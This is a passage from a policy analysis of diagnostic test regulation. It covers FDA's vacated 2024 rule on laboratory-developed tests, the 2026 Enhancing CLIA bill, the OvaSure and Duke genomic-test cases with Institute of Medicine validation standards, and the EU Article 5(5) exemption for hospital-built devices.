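The agency's more specific objection to Kim and colleagues was that laboratories had modified most of the assays the paper counted as FDA-approved, in ways the approval did not cover. A modified kit is legally an LDT, so the paper mostly compared LDTs with other LDTs, which is a serious flaw. The modifications also suggest that FDA approval protects patients less than it appears to, because a hospital may buy an approved kit and then run it differently.

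The point about averages is weaker than FDA made it sound. Averages can't show whether a particular test is safe, but FDA was proposing to regulate the whole class, and average performance is relevant to that decision. The agency's better argument was that it had never claimed all LDTs were bad, only that some were and nobody could tell which.

Commenters also cited a study by Benayed and colleagues (2019) as proof that LDTs catch what approved tests miss. The study used an unapproved test to look for fused and rearranged genes in lung cancer, which the same developer's FDA-authorised test was not designed to detect. The unapproved test found them in 33 patients. Ten received a drug as a result, and the researchers reported that 80 per cent of those ten benefited. FDA recalculated this as two out of 33, or 6 per cent, and said that other authorised tests could have identified both patients.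 FDA defensibly didn't count patients whose cancer merely stopped growing, but it was wrong to include 23 patients who never took the drug and so could not have benefited from it. FDA's more useful finding was that authorised tests would have missed only two of the ten treated patients. The cancer progressed in one and stayed stable in the other.

FDA made concessions on two other studies. One it had cited found large differences between tests of tumour mutational burden, a measure doctors use to pick patients for immunotherapy. Two of those tests were FDA-authorised, and the agency acknowledged that the results did not show LDTs to be worse. It also stopped citing a European lung cancer study after a commenter pointed out that a company with a stake in the result had paid for it.

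The evidence supports FDA's claim that quality varies and that some tests are poor, but it doesn't show that LDTs are generally worse than approved kits. It strongly supports the cheaper duties, which are to register tests, publish their performance and report errors, because these would help identify the poor tests. Whether to examine every test before use is more debatable.

### The 2024 rule and what it spared

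FDA published the rule on 6 May 2024. It added only the words "including when the manufacturer of these products is a laboratory" to the regulation's text defining diagnostic products as devices. The practical change was a plan to start enforcing the device rules in five stages.

| From | What FDA would expect of laboratories |
|---|---|
| May 2025 | Report harmful malfunctions and corrections, and keep complaint files |
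| May 2026 | Register, list their tests, meet labelling rules and follow the rules for clinical investigations |
| May 2027 | Follow quality rules for design and production |
| November 2027 | Submit high-risk tests for premarket review |
| May 2028 | Submit other tests that need premarket review |

The order was sensible because FDA would learn about dangerous tests first, then get a list of all tests, before it had to review any. The later stages were also more expensive. FDA put the average cost of the first two stages at about $75,000 per laboratory, and the average cost of premarket review and the quality rules at about $1.26 million.

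The draft rule had no general exception for tests already in use, but FDA added one after receiving more than 6,500 comments. A laboratory that had started offering a test before FDA issued the rule would still have to register it, label it and report problems, but it could skip premarket review and most of the quality rules. It would lose this protection if it changed the test's purpose or how the test worked, added significantly different technology such as artificial intelligence, or made the test perform worse. FDA expected ordinary improvements to bring most old tests into the full system over time. Laboratories could instead have left old tests unchanged, since improving them would be expensive.

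Another exception gave the same relief to a laboratory inside a healthcare system that made a test for the system's own patients, if no FDA-authorised test met their needs. Examples were tests for rare diseases, and tests for children where the authorised kit covered only adults. A test would not qualify just because it was cheaper or somewhat more accurate than an authorised kit. The exception would end for a given test once FDA authorised a suitable alternative. FDA limited the exception to integrated healthcare systems because it accepted part of the directors' argument, that doctors and laboratories with the same employer talk to each other and share responsibility for the patient.

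FDA would also have accepted New York's approval of a test in place of its own review, but only for the version New York had approved. It planned to leave a few other groups of tests alone, including forensic tests, tests that match organ donors with recipients, and tests that the military and veterans' health systems make for their own patients.

### The court's reasons

The American Clinical Laboratory Association, a trade group whose members include Quest Diagnostics and Labcorp, sued on 29 May 2024, and AMP sued in August. On 31 March 2025 Judge Sean Jordan, of the federal court for the Eastern District of Texas, vacated the rule nationwide. He ruled that FDA had no power to regulate LDTs as devices. He did not decide whether LDTs are good or bad, or whether FDA's change of policy was reasonable.

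Papagiannopoulos explains the court's reasoning that the statute defines a device through a list of physical objects, such as instruments, machines, implants and in vitro reagents. A laboratory-developed test, in the court's view, is a service that trained professionals perform at a doctor's request. A radiologist who reads an X-ray uses a device, the X-ray machine, but the reading is not a device. The court thought that FDA's term "test system" blurred this distinction because it covered both a packaged kit for sale and the assortment of tools that laboratory staff use.

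Congress set up the device system in 1976 and rewrote the laboratory law, CLIA, in 1988. The court also reasoned that most of CLIA would have been pointless if FDA could already regulate laboratory tests. The court found it implausible that every LDT was an unapproved device, since tens of thousands of professionals would then have been breaking a criminal law for nearly fifty years, protected only by FDA's choice not to enforce it.

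FDA had argued that reagents and instruments that work together to produce a result form an apparatus, whoever assembles them. It also argued that CLIA does not cover test design, and that FDA had claimed authority over laboratory-developed tests since 1977. The court found no such claim before a 1992 draft guide. Until 2024 a court might have deferred to FDA's reading of an unclear statute, but in *Loper Bright* the Supreme Court told judges to decide such questions themselves. Papagiannopoulos thinks the older approach might have produced a different result.

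The court's distinction makes sense as a reading of the word "device", but it has little to do with the risk to patients. A company is selling a device if it sells a kit to fifty hospitals, but providing a service if those hospitals send samples to its laboratory, and a patient who gets a wrong result is no better off in the second case.

The government did not appeal, and on 19 September 2025 FDA restored the earlier text of its regulation. According to Arnold & Porter's *Oversight of Laboratory Developed Tests One Year After ACLA v. FDA* (2026), FDA still claims authority over the kits, reagents, instruments and software that laboratories buy, so the intended-use test for research-only products still applies to their makers. The law firm expects enforcement to stay limited. For most LDTs, no federal rule now requires proof that the result accurately reflects anything about the patient's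 disease. The court defined LDTs as tests that a single laboratory develops and performs, but did not explain what happens when several organisations share the work.

### The 2026 bill and the CMS inquiry

Representative Neal Dunn of Florida introduced a bill on 19 May 2026 that would write the court's conclusion into law and put CMS in charge. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *Enhancing Clinical Laboratory Innovation and Access Act of 2026* (2026), LDTs would not count as devices. Starting two years after enactment, laboratories could use an LDT on patients only with "a reasonable assurance of analytical and clinical validity". Analytical validity means the test measures its target accurately, and clinical validity means the result is reliable for its stated medical purpose.

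Laboratories would not need advance approval. Covington's *Enhancing Clinical Laboratory Innovation and Access Act (Enhancing CLIA Act) of 2026* (2026) summarises the other main duties. Laboratories would enter each test in a central CMS database, with its purpose and a summary of its performance. They would report inaccurate results that caused serious harm within five days if a patient died or the public faced an imminent threat, and quarterly otherwise. CMS could order a laboratory to stop offering a test if it had credible information that the test was not valid. It could not review a test's validity for purposes that an approved third party had already endorsed.

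The database would largely fill the gap that the biotin case exposed. The reporting duty would help less, because it depends on the laboratory knowing that a wrong result caused serious harm, and a distant laboratory rarely finds out what happened to a patient. The evidence standard is also loose. A laboratory must document clinical validity, but it can rely on any one of several kinds of evidence, including case histories. The bill's definition of an LDT covers any suitably certified laboratory under the same corporate parent, so a national chain could develop a test in one place and run it in all the others. The exemption FDA described was narrower and required one laboratory to do everything.

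In June 2026 the bill had no cosponsors and no companion bill in the Senate, and its sponsor was due to retire at the end of the year, according to Discoveries in Health Policy (2026). It will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in January 2027.

CMS might be able to act under its existing powers. Epstein Becker Green's *CMS Seeks Broad Stakeholder Input on CLIA Regulations* (2026) reported that on 16 July 2026 CMS and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention asked the public how to update the CLIA regulations, including how laboratories should validate tests that FDA has not reviewed. In its reply, AMP asked CMS to require laboratories to establish the clinical validity of every LDT they offer. It argued that CMS already has this power because the statute requires laboratories to ensure that their tests are "valid and reliable". AMP had sued to stop FDA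 from regulating LDTs, so its request suggests that the two sides disagree more about who should check the tests than about what laboratories should prove.

### Why reliance makes an exemption hard to end

FDA spared existing tests mainly because people had come to depend on them. The clearest examples are patients whom doctors monitor over time. A transplant patient needs regular measurements of the drugs that prevent rejection, and a cancer patient in remission may need repeated tests for traces of disease. If the laboratory stops offering the test, the doctor may not be able to compare another laboratory's results with the earlier ones. FDA also mentioned doctors who had signed long-term contracts for particular tests and laboratories that had invested on the assumption that the exemption would continue.

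These harms would come quickly, and doctors could identify the patients affected. The harm from bad tests is spread over people who mostly don't know their result was wrong. So a regulator who ends an exemption hears from people who would lose a useful test, but hardly ever from the people it would protect from a bad one.

FDA believed that an appreciable share of existing LDTs helped patients, but it had no list of the tests and no performance data, so it could not tell which ones. It considered giving laboratories more time, or requiring review only for high-risk tests. It rejected both because neither would reduce costs enough to keep laboratories from dropping good tests along with bad ones, and the high-risk tests were the most expensive to review. So it spared every test already in use from review and hoped to find the worst ones through labels and error reports.

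Each delay also increased the number of tests that would be exempt from review. FDA proposed the rule in October 2023 and issued it seven months later. It chose the later date as the cut-off because patients might have begun to rely on new tests in between. At FDA's estimate of about 10,000 new tests a year, the later cut-off alone would have exempted nearly 6,000 more tests. It also gave laboratories a reason to launch tests before the deadline.

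Earlier delays had been much longer. Papagiannopoulos recounts that FDA dropped its 1992 draft after laboratories objected, and told them it did not intend to use its authority routinely. It claimed the power again in 1996 and 1997 but did not use it. In 2010 it said it was reconsidering, and in 2014 it drafted a plan to phase in regulation over nine years. A House committee told FDA to stop in 2016, and FDA shelved the plan in January 2017. In 2020 the government's own health lawyers questioned whether FDA had the authority at all. By 2024 the laboratories could point to decades in which FDA had not regulated them and Congress had not told it to. The court treated this history as a sign that the power had never existed.

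Congress has faced the same problem with existing tests. The VALID Act, an earlier bill that would have given FDA a new system for regulating diagnostics, would have exempted every LDT already in use, according to CAP's *Senate HELP Committee Advances VALID Act to Senate Floor*. The 2026 bill would apply its validity standard to old tests too, but laboratories would have to file a summary of the clinical evidence only for tests first offered at least two years after enactment, and only if no third party had endorsed them. Under both bills, the tests used on the most patients would receive the least scrutiny.

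Laboratories have a reasonable complaint. They built a business under a practice that the government maintained for decades, and many of their tests are good. FDA always reserved the right to enforce the rules, but it didn't do so for fifty years, which gave laboratories little reason to prepare.

Regulators could have required registration and error reports much earlier. Some commenters suggested that FDA start with these and decide about review later. FDA refused to wait, arguing that the number of tests and the risk to patients would only grow. It might have been right in 2024, but the suggestion would have been a good one in 1992, when the CLIA regulations took effect. CMS was by then inspecting the laboratories, and nobody disputed its authority over them. If it had also collected the name, purpose and yearly volume of each LDT, it could have seen when a hospital's test became a national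 product, and asked for evidence while only a few hundred patients depended on the test.

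## Validating a research test before it guides treatment

Anyone who wants to turn a research finding into a test for patients has to show that it holds outside the original study. In 2008 a large testing company sold a blood test for ovarian cancer based on one published university study. From 2007 to 2010, doctors at Duke University used tests to choose chemotherapy for cancer patients in three trials, but the data supporting those tests turned out to be wrong. The Duke case led the Institute of Medicine, which advised the US government on health, to set out the checks a research test should pass before it guides treatment.

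### OvaSure: from publication to sale in four months

Doctors usually find ovarian cancer late. Of women whose cancer had not spread, 92 per cent survived five years, but doctors found only 19 per cent of cases that early. Laboratory Corporation of America (LabCorp), one of the largest US testing companies, gave these figures when it launched its test, in an announcement carried by CLP, a magazine for laboratory staff. Doctors could already measure a protein called CA-125 in the blood, but fibroids, endometriosis and other cancers can also raise it.

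Researchers at Yale University measured CA-125 and five other proteins in 362 healthy women and 156 women with newly diagnosed ovarian cancer. They built a model on some of the samples and tested it on the rest, which came from 181 healthy women and 43 with cancer. Alvero, Azori and colleagues (2008) reported in *Diagnostic markers for early detection of ovarian cancer* that the model classified 221 of these 224 women correctly.

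LabCorp had an exclusive licence from Yale. According to UConn Health, LabCorp vice president Eric Lindblom said the test could reach the market within the year because laboratory tests did not need FDA approval. LabCorp began selling the test as OvaSure on 23 June 2008, four months after the paper appeared, for $220 to $240, and offered it to women at high risk, such as those with a family history of the disease. In July the Society of Gynecologic Oncology called for more research before anyone offered the test outside a study, according to *FDA Takes Action on Ovarian Cancer Screening Test* in the US National Cancer Institute's newsletter.

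### What 95.3 and 99.4 per cent mean for a patient

LabCorp advertised a sensitivity of 95.3 per cent and a specificity of 99.4 per cent. Sensitivity is the share of women with cancer whom the test flags, here 41 of 43. Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom it clears, here 180 of 181. A woman who has just received a positive result needs a different number, the positive predictive value (PPV), which is the share of positive results that are true. It depends on how common the disease is among the women tested:

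PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

The table applies the advertised figures to 100,000 women.

| Women who have cancer | Cancers found | False alarms | Positive results that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 47,650 | 300 | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 953 | 594 | 62% |
| 1 in 2,500 | 38 | 600 | 6% |

The number of false alarms hardly changes between the last two rows because nearly all the women in both are healthy. But the number of cancers falls from 1,000 to 40, so false alarms far outnumber true ones.

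Aliza Leiser, a member of the Yale team, told a meeting of cancer specialists that the test had a PPV of 99.3 per cent, according to Patient Care's *SGO*. That was true of the study group, in which about 30 per cent of the women had cancer. For the general population, where about 1 woman in 2,500 has the disease, Leiser gave a PPV of 12.6 per cent and called it acceptable for screening. That figure assumed a specificity of 99.7 per cent. With the 99.4 per cent that LabCorp advertised, false alarms double and the PPV drops to 6 per cent.

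Even the 99.4 per cent figure was uncertain, because it came from one false positive among 181 women. The actual false-positive rate could plausibly have been as high as about 3 per cent. At that rate, screening 100,000 ordinary women would produce about 3,000 false alarms, and roughly 1 in 80 positive results would come from a woman with cancer.

The 6 per cent figure is too low for the women LabCorp was selling to, who were at higher risk. If 40 of every 100 women with a particular mutation develop ovarian cancer over 40 years, about 1 in 100 develops it in a given year, so the middle row of the table is a fair guide for a yearly test. About four in ten positive results would still be false. A family history of breast cancer also counted as high risk, and many women who qualified that way would have a much lower chance of having ovarian cancer on the day of the test.

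A false alarm was serious because doctors could confirm ovarian cancer only by surgery. Gil Mor, who led the Yale work, argued that OvaSure might reduce surgery. Women with mutations in the BRCA genes, which raise the risk, often have their ovaries removed as a precaution, and a negative result might let some of them wait. HCPLive's *Ovarian cancer test premature* summarised his argument from a *New York Times* article. His argument holds only if the test catches cancers early. In Leiser's data, the test missed 4 of 37 early cancers and none of the 123 advanced ones, but doctors had already diagnosed all of these women.

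Researchers later tested similar markers on blood that a large screening trial had stored before women were diagnosed. According to the review *Ovarian cancer screening*, panels of six to eight markers did no better than CA-125 alone, even on samples from the 12 months before diagnosis. The evidence therefore doesn't support postponing surgery after a negative result.

One early customer, Jean McKibben of Colorado, had already been treated for ovarian cancer twice when her CA-125 began to rise again. She sent LabCorp a blood sample the day after the launch. She told the St. Louis Beacon (*New ovarian cancer test shows promise*, 2008) that the result gave her "zero chance" of having ovarian cancer. A scan then showed a mass on her liver. Lindblom replied that LabCorp's technical notes for doctors described a test for new cancers, not for recurrence. But a previous ovarian cancer is one of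 the usual criteria for high risk, so a doctor could easily have thought the test suited her.

### FDA's two objections

Steven Gutman, who ran FDA's office for diagnostic tests, wrote to LabCorp on 7 August 2008 to object that Yale had measured the test's accuracy on healthy volunteers and women already diagnosed with ovarian cancer, two groups unlike the women who would buy it (Gutman, 2008, *OvaSure™ Manufacturer Letter*). This problem is called spectrum bias. Healthy volunteers are less likely to have the other conditions that raise the markers, and women with diagnosed cancer mostly have advanced disease, which is easier to detect. Both differences make a test look more accurate than it will be for a woman with a cyst or a small, undiagnosed tumour.

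FDA met LabCorp on 5 September and raised a different objection in a warning letter on 29 September. In FDA's *Laboratory Corporation of America Warning Letter* (2008), Gutman wrote that Yale's investigators had designed, developed and validated OvaSure, and that other companies made its materials to Yale's specifications. So OvaSure was not the kind of laboratory-developed test that FDA usually left alone. LabCorp had neither approval to sell it nor an approved exemption to study it.

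The first objection concerned the patients, but FDA's legal case rested on the second. That case would have failed if LabCorp's own scientists had designed the same test from the same samples. FDA could then have acted on the weak evidence only by giving up its general policy on laboratory tests.

Samuel Eberts, LabCorp's general counsel, replied on 20 October that laboratory-developed tests were not medical devices and that Yale had only licensed intellectual property to the company (Fiano, 2008, *LabCorp Discontinues OvaSure Testing Services Due to FDA Warning*). He called FDA's position "unprecedented", according to Medical Device Daily, and said that many laboratory tests had begun in universities. He was probably right that a strict reading of FDA's second objection would have caught a lot of useful tests. LabCorp nevertheless stopped selling OvaSure on 24 October, after four months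 on the market, to keep good relations with regulators.

The 2025 court ruling later confirmed Eberts's claim that laboratory-developed tests are not devices, but the critics were right about the science. Watrowski, Obermayr and colleagues (2022) report in *Biomarker-Based Models for Preoperative Assessment of Adnexal Mass* that criticism from scientists and the FDA led to a correction of the overestimated results.

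### Duke: choosing chemotherapy with faulty tests

At Duke, Anil Potti and Joseph Nevins tried to predict which drug would work on a patient's tumour from its gene expression, meaning which genes are active in it and how strongly. They started with tumour cell lines that other scientists had already tested against many drugs. For each drug, they picked the most sensitive and most resistant lines, found genes whose activity differed between the two groups, and built a model that scored new tumours. Their paper appeared online in *Nature Medicine* in October 2006. This account comes mostly from the Institute of Medicine's *Evolution of Translational Omics* (2012), which includes an appendix on the case.

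Doctors at MD Anderson Cancer Center wanted to use the method and asked two statisticians there, Keith Baggerly and Kevin Coombes, to check it. Baggerly and Coombes first sent questions to Potti and Nevins on 8 November 2006. They could not reproduce the published results from the published data. They found gene lists shifted by one row, so that the entries named the wrong genes, and a figure with the labels for sensitive and resistant cell lines swapped. Even after they corrected for the shift, the data did not yield four of the genes reported in a later paper on the drug cisplatin. The Duke team had cited those four genes as a biological reason to believe the test.

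The correspondence broke down in June 2007. In November *Nature Medicine* published the statisticians' criticisms with a reply from Potti and Nevins, who admitted some errors but said the tests had worked on independent data. They treated most of the mistakes as clerical. Three journals rejected further letters from the statisticians.

Meanwhile, Duke had begun using the tests on patients. The Institute's introduction places the launch of the three trials between October 2007 and April 2008, but its appendix shows that the first was enrolling by June 2007.

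| Patients | Drugs whose effect the tests predicted | Began | Enrolled by July 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced lung cancer | Cisplatin | June 2007 | 47 of 80 planned |
| Early lung cancer | Pemetrexed and vinorelbine | October 2007 | 24 of 117 |
| Early breast cancer | Doxorubicin and docetaxel | April 2008 | 56 of 270 |

The 127 patients received chemotherapy that depended on tests with very little evidence. Duke had tried the cisplatin test on ovarian cancer cells and ovarian tumours, but did not report trying it on lung tumours. It had tried the pemetrexed test only on 17 lung cancer cell lines, and it seems never to have published the vinorelbine test. In March 2008 Potti wrote in a grant application that it was "probably a little bit premature" to use the pemetrexed test to sort patients. The early lung cancer trial, which had opened five months earlier, was already using it that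 way.

Baggerly and Coombes published a full critique in the *Annals of Applied Statistics* in September 2009 and warned that the tests could be putting patients at risk. The National Cancer Institute (NCI), which had separately found problems in a related proposal, contacted Duke the same month. Duke suspended the trials in October and hired two outside statisticians to review the methods. The reviewers called the approach "viable and likely to succeed", and Duke restarted the trials early in 2010.

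In April 2010 NCI found that it was partly funding the cisplatin trial, which gave it a reason to ask for the data and code. Its staff could not reproduce the results either. On 16 July *The Cancer Letter*, a newsletter for cancer specialists, reported that Potti had misstated his credentials. Three days later 31 statisticians and bioinformatics experts wrote to NCI's director about the trials. Duke suspended the trials again on 23 July, then ended two in November and the third in February 2011.

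The final evidence came from comparing the team's data with the originals. In one set of 133 breast cancer patients, the Duke file had the correct totals of 34 who responded to treatment and 99 who did not. But 24 patients had the wrong label, 12 in each direction, so a check of the totals would have missed the error. The test appeared to work only with the wrong labels. The Duke group withdrew several papers. In one retraction notice, *Retraction* (2011), Salter, Acharya and colleagues acknowledged that two of the predictors failed on correctly labelled data.

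### Why Duke's own checks missed it

Duke had the usual committees. They failed mainly because each took the science on trust from somebody else.

The cancer centre's protocol committee reviewed the trials for scientific merit but apparently relied on the journals that had accepted the papers. At least one of them, *Nature Medicine*, had missed an obvious sign of trouble in its paper, which cited a statistical method for survival times in an analysis that had no survival times. The ethics board dealt with consent and safety and relied on the protocol committee for the science.

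The cancer centre would normally have run the trials and managed the data, but because the trials involved genomics, a separate Duke institute with less experience of clinical trials took charge. Some outcome data did not go into secure databases, so the investigators could have seen individual patients' results. The institute set up its own safety board, but one member had worked closely with the lead investigators on similar research. Some investigators did not disclose their patents on the tests or their ties to companies formed to sell them.

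The outside review could have made up for all this, but Duke let the people under review influence it. On 9 November 2009, while the reviewers were working, Baggerly sent Duke a report that every sample in newly posted validation data carried the wrong label. Nevins asked the university to withhold the report from the reviewers, and it did, out of concern that the report might bias them. The reviewers endorsed the work even though they wrote that they could not find the methods described well enough to repeat it. They also accepted Potti and Nevins's false statement that no trial was using the pemetrexed test.

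When Duke later contacted 162 co-authors of Potti's papers, none had previously raised concerns or asked for a retraction. Some staff said they were glad the university was looking into the matter. University leaders had thought the dispute was a technical argument between statisticians until the 2009 paper stated that patients might be getting the wrong drugs.

### The exemption that requires a review

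FDA could have checked the tests before the trials began. An investigational device exemption (IDE) lets researchers use an unapproved device on people in a study without meeting the rules for selling it. If the study poses a significant risk, FDA must approve it first. Other studies need only an ethics board's approval and some basic safeguards. The IDE is therefore much stricter than a research-use-only label, which a maker can print without approval.

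Duke's ethics board decided that the trials did not need FDA's approval. It understood that FDA did not count computational models as devices. It also reasoned that the tests posed no significant risk, because they only chose among standard treatments. In 2009 FDA told the investigators that the tests had to go through the investigational device exemption process. Potti changed the protocols and wrote back for clarification. The FDA centre that should have received the letter has no record of it, and the board took the lack of a reply to mean the trials could go ahead.

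The board's argument about standard treatments had some merit, but it held only if the tests were at worst useless, and nobody independent had confirmed even that. Suppose each of two drugs helps 30 patients in 100, and they are different patients. If a useless test chose between the drugs at random, about 30 patients would still be helped. But a test built on reversed labels would steer patients towards the drug that wouldn't help them, and far fewer than 30 might benefit. The board's chair later agreed that the trials had needed an IDE.

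The Institute thought an FDA review would probably have exposed some of the problems, since the agency would have asked for validation data and a fixed version of each model. That is plausible but can't be proved. An FDA official also told the committee that universities had submitted fewer IDE applications for tests than the agency expected, so Duke was probably not the only one that hadn't applied. Since the 2025 court ruling, the FDA has had no obvious legal basis for requiring an IDE before a trial uses a laboratory-developed test.

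### The Institute of Medicine's line

Duke had already concluded that the tests were invalid when the Institute's committee met, so the committee concentrated on how the tests had reached patients and on a procedure to prevent this from happening again. It wrote the procedure for "omics" tests, which use a computational model to combine many molecular measurements, but much of the procedure would suit any test that works by calculation.

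Such tests are prone to overfitting, where a model learns chance patterns in its data. Suppose a researcher measures 20,000 genes in ten cell lines, five sensitive to a drug and five resistant, and no gene has anything to do with the drug. Each gene still has a 2 in 252 chance of separating the two groups perfectly, so about 160 genes will do so by luck. A model built on those genes will look accurate on the original ten cell lines but fail on new samples.

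Researchers first write down every step of the test, from the raw measurement to the prediction, including the threshold for a positive result, and then stop changing the test. The Duke team had used different thresholds for breast and ovarian tumours, so the two studies could not have been validating a single fixed test.

Next, researchers confirm the fixed test on samples that suit its intended use and were not used to build it. If possible, whoever runs the test should not know the patients' outcomes until the results are in. If someone outside the team holds the outcomes, the team cannot mislabel them. The committee also wanted researchers to share their data and code so that others could repeat the work. It allowed them to skip confirmation on independent samples in exceptional cases where none were available, but this carried a higher risk of failure later.

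Splitting one collection of samples in two, as the Yale team did, is weaker validation than it appears, because both halves share features particular to the same clinics. A model can perform worse on patients from other hospitals. Watrowski and colleagues, for example, built a model from four of OvaSure's six proteins, using 279 women with suspicious ovarian tumours at three European hospitals. They measured how often it ranked a woman with cancer above a woman without it, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score was 0.98 for the original 279 women and 0.82 for 77 women from two other hospitals.

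The test then moves to a clinical laboratory certified under CLIA, the federal laboratory law, and the laboratory validates it as it would any other test. The committee advised researchers to talk to FDA before this stage. When the team measured the tests' performance, Duke's laboratory had only registered under CLIA, meaning it had applied for a certificate. It received the certificate while the trials were running.

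The Institute of Medicine drew a "bright line" between validating a test and using it to guide treatment. Researchers should fully define and validate a test, and stop changing it, before it guides any patient's treatment, even in a trial. If they change it after that, they have to validate it and get the ethics board's approval again, and perhaps consult FDA. A substantial change during a trial may mean starting the trial over.

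A test can separate patients who do well from those who do badly and still not help anyone, because the result may not give doctors a reason to treat them differently. The committee described three ways to find out whether using a test improves patients' health. Researchers can run it on stored samples from a finished trial, run it in a new trial without letting it affect treatment, or let it direct treatment in a new trial. Letting the test direct treatment requires an investigational device exemption (IDE).

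NCI had used the second design for another Duke test, a score for lung cancer. Because it worried that differences between laboratory batches might distort the score, NCI insisted that the trial keep the results hidden and not use them to choose treatment. When NCI re-examined the score in 2009 and 2010, it found the model unstable and had it removed from the trial, where it had not affected any patient's treatment. Hospitals now test AI in similar "silent trials".

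### What the procedure costs in time

LabCorp argued that selling its ovarian cancer test early could save lives. About 15,500 American women were expected to die of the disease in 2008, and earlier detection could have saved some of them. If a test works, each year spent on validation leads to deaths that the test could have prevented, and a regulator who never counts those deaths will ask for too much evidence.

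OVA1, another blood test that combines several proteins, gives some idea of the delay. FDA cleared it in 2009 after five years of development and clinical testing, according to *A Perspective on Ovarian Cancer Biomarkers*. Its makers also accepted a much narrower use. Doctors may use it only for women who already need surgery for an ovarian mass, to help decide whether to refer them to a cancer specialist. A false positive may therefore lead to an unnecessary referral, but not to an unnecessary operation. The narrow use also made the evidence easier to collect. OVA1's trial had 516 eligible women, according to *Potential Markers for Detection and Monitoring of Ovarian Cancer*, whereas a screening trial of that size in the general population would probably include no cancers.

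New clinical trials take up most of that time. The steps before the bright line can be much quicker, especially if suitable samples already exist. NCI demanded the original data from Duke on 29 June 2010. A university statistician compared them with the files behind the cisplatin test, and Duke reported the corrupted datasets on 22 October, less than four months later. Baggerly and Coombes had raised their first questions seven months before the first patient enrolled, so Duke could have done this check then without delaying the trials much. Skipping it led to three years of trials that enrolled about a quarter of the planned patients and produced nothing usable.

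So the delay is a weak argument against the early steps and a better one against requiring proof of improved health before any use. Trials that test for improved health are expensive and often take many years, and neither FDA nor CLIA requires them before a test goes on sale. The committee didn't ask for them either. It set its threshold at the point when a test first guides treatment, including treatment in the trial that will measure the benefit.

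Confirmation studies are also hard to fund. Funders have generally not paid for them because they don't consider them original research, so the committee asked them to start. The committee accepted that its recommendations might mean more oversight at some universities, and it advised institutions that could not follow them to consider not turning such research into tests for patients. Small centres would then have to find a partner to develop their ideas.

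The rule about changes is hardest to follow for a laboratory that keeps improving its test. The Institute of Medicine accepted that a modest change, such as a simpler laboratory method that leaves the results the same, would probably not disturb a trial, but someone has to show that the results are the same. A laboratory can do this cheaply by keeping a set of stored samples with known outcomes and running each new version on it. It needs to replace the samples from time to time, because developers who keep adjusting a model until it does well on the same set will eventually overfit to it.

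## Exempting tools that hospitals build for themselves

EU law lets hospitals build their own equipment, software and tests for their own patients, as Duke did in the United States, if they meet certain conditions. These are listed in Article 5(5) of two 2017 regulations, one on medical devices (2017/745) and one on in vitro diagnostics (2017/746), which are tests on samples such as blood or tissue. A manufacturer normally has to put a CE mark on a device to declare that it meets the rules, and for riskier devices an independent certification body has to agree first. A hospital that meets every condition in Article 5(5) does not need the mark. American regulators have never written down a similar list for laboratory-developed tests, the nearest US counterpart.

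The hospital still has to meet the regulations' general safety and performance requirements, but usually nobody outside the hospital checks this before the device reaches patients. Legemiddelverket, Norway's medicines agency, tells hospitals that they must meet every condition to qualify for the exemption. It also says that each hospital must decide for itself whether it qualifies, and that the agency has no duty to do so.

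Suppose a hospital's data team writes software to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Every hour the software calculates a risk score from each patient's temperature, pulse, blood pressure and laboratory results, and it alerts the ward nurse if the score passes a threshold. This is medical device software, so the hospital needs either a CE mark or a legal reason for not having one. The only such reason is Article 5(5), unless the software is part of a formal clinical investigation or a regulator has granted a derogation.

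### The conditions and what each prevents

*Guidance on the health institution exemption under Article 5(5)* (2023) explains how national regulators read the article. It was issued by the Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), where those regulators meet under a chair from the European Commission. The guidance is not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the article means.

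The hospital may not transfer the device to another legal entity. This keeps the people who built the tool in the same organisation as the people who rely on it, much like the closeness that justified the American exemption in the 1970s. A nurse who gets nonsensical alerts can call the programmers, and the same management is responsible for both. However, MDCG treats several hospitals in different places as one legal entity if they belong to one health institution and share a registration number and quality system, while two organisations in the same building may be separate entities. Countries organise hospitals differently, so a hospital group might be able to run its sepsis tool at every site in one country but need a CE mark to do the same in another.

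The exemption also excludes devices made on an industrial scale, so that a hospital can't become a manufacturer without taking on a manufacturer's duties. Neither regulation defines "industrial scale", and MDCG wants regulators to decide case by case, considering volume, commercial aspects and the manufacturing process. It also says a hospital should not make more devices than it estimates its patients need. That limit is workable for splints but hardly restrains software, because a single copy can score every patient the hospital admits. MDCG accepts that a laboratory can analyse a large number of samples with its own test without making the test industrial. By the same reasoning, the sepsis tool could probably score 100,000 patients a year without counting as industrial.

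A quality management system for the sepsis software would record who may change the model, how they test a change, and which version was running on a given day, so that this knowledge does not depend on one person's memory. If the team later found a fault, it could use these records to identify the affected patients. Diagnostic laboratories must also comply with ISO 15189, the international standard for medical laboratories, or with national rules. MDCG warns that ISO 15189 alone is not enough, because it does not cover how a laboratory manufactures a test.

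The hospital must explain in writing why no equivalent device on the market meets its patients' needs well enough. This stops hospitals from using the exemption to avoid buying a reviewed product, and MDCG rules out devices that a hospital makes purely to save or earn money. MDCG's examples of unmet needs include a hospital that treats children when the CE-marked devices are only for adults, and women taking certain breast cancer drugs, whose levels of the hormone oestradiol are too low for commercial tests and need a more sensitive method. The sepsis team would have to search the market before it started. If it found a CE-marked sepsis product, it would have to show that its patients or setting were different enough, or that the product did not perform well enough for them, and for that it would need data on both tools. It would also have to repeat the search regularly.

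The hospital has to publish a declaration with its name and address, the device's identity and intended use, and any safety requirement the device does not fully meet, with the reason. This partly makes up for the lack of a register. A patient can find out that the hospital uses a home-made sepsis tool, though MDCG's model form has no column for how often the tool is wrong. Regulators can ask for much more, including design and performance data, complaints and corrective actions, but they first have to know which hospital to ask. Some countries require hospitals to notify regulators, and MDCG tells hospitals to check whether theirs does.

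Finally, the hospital must review its experience with the device in clinical use and correct any problems. A sepsis model can get worse even if nobody changes it, for example because the hospital buys new monitors or begins to admit older patients. The article does not require hospitals to report incidents to a regulator, though national law may. Where national law does not, a flaw that several hospitals' tools share could go unnoticed, as the biotin problem could in laboratories.

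### Which event ends the exemption

| Event | Does the sepsis tool stay exempt? |
|---|---|
| Doctors start to use it every day on all wards | Yes, if the hospital keeps meeting the conditions |
| The team retrains the model | Yes, if it evaluates and documents important changes |
| Another site of the same legal entity installs it | Yes |
| A hospital in a different legal entity installs it or gets a login | No |
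| A spin-off company sells it | No |
| Patients use it at home through an app | No |
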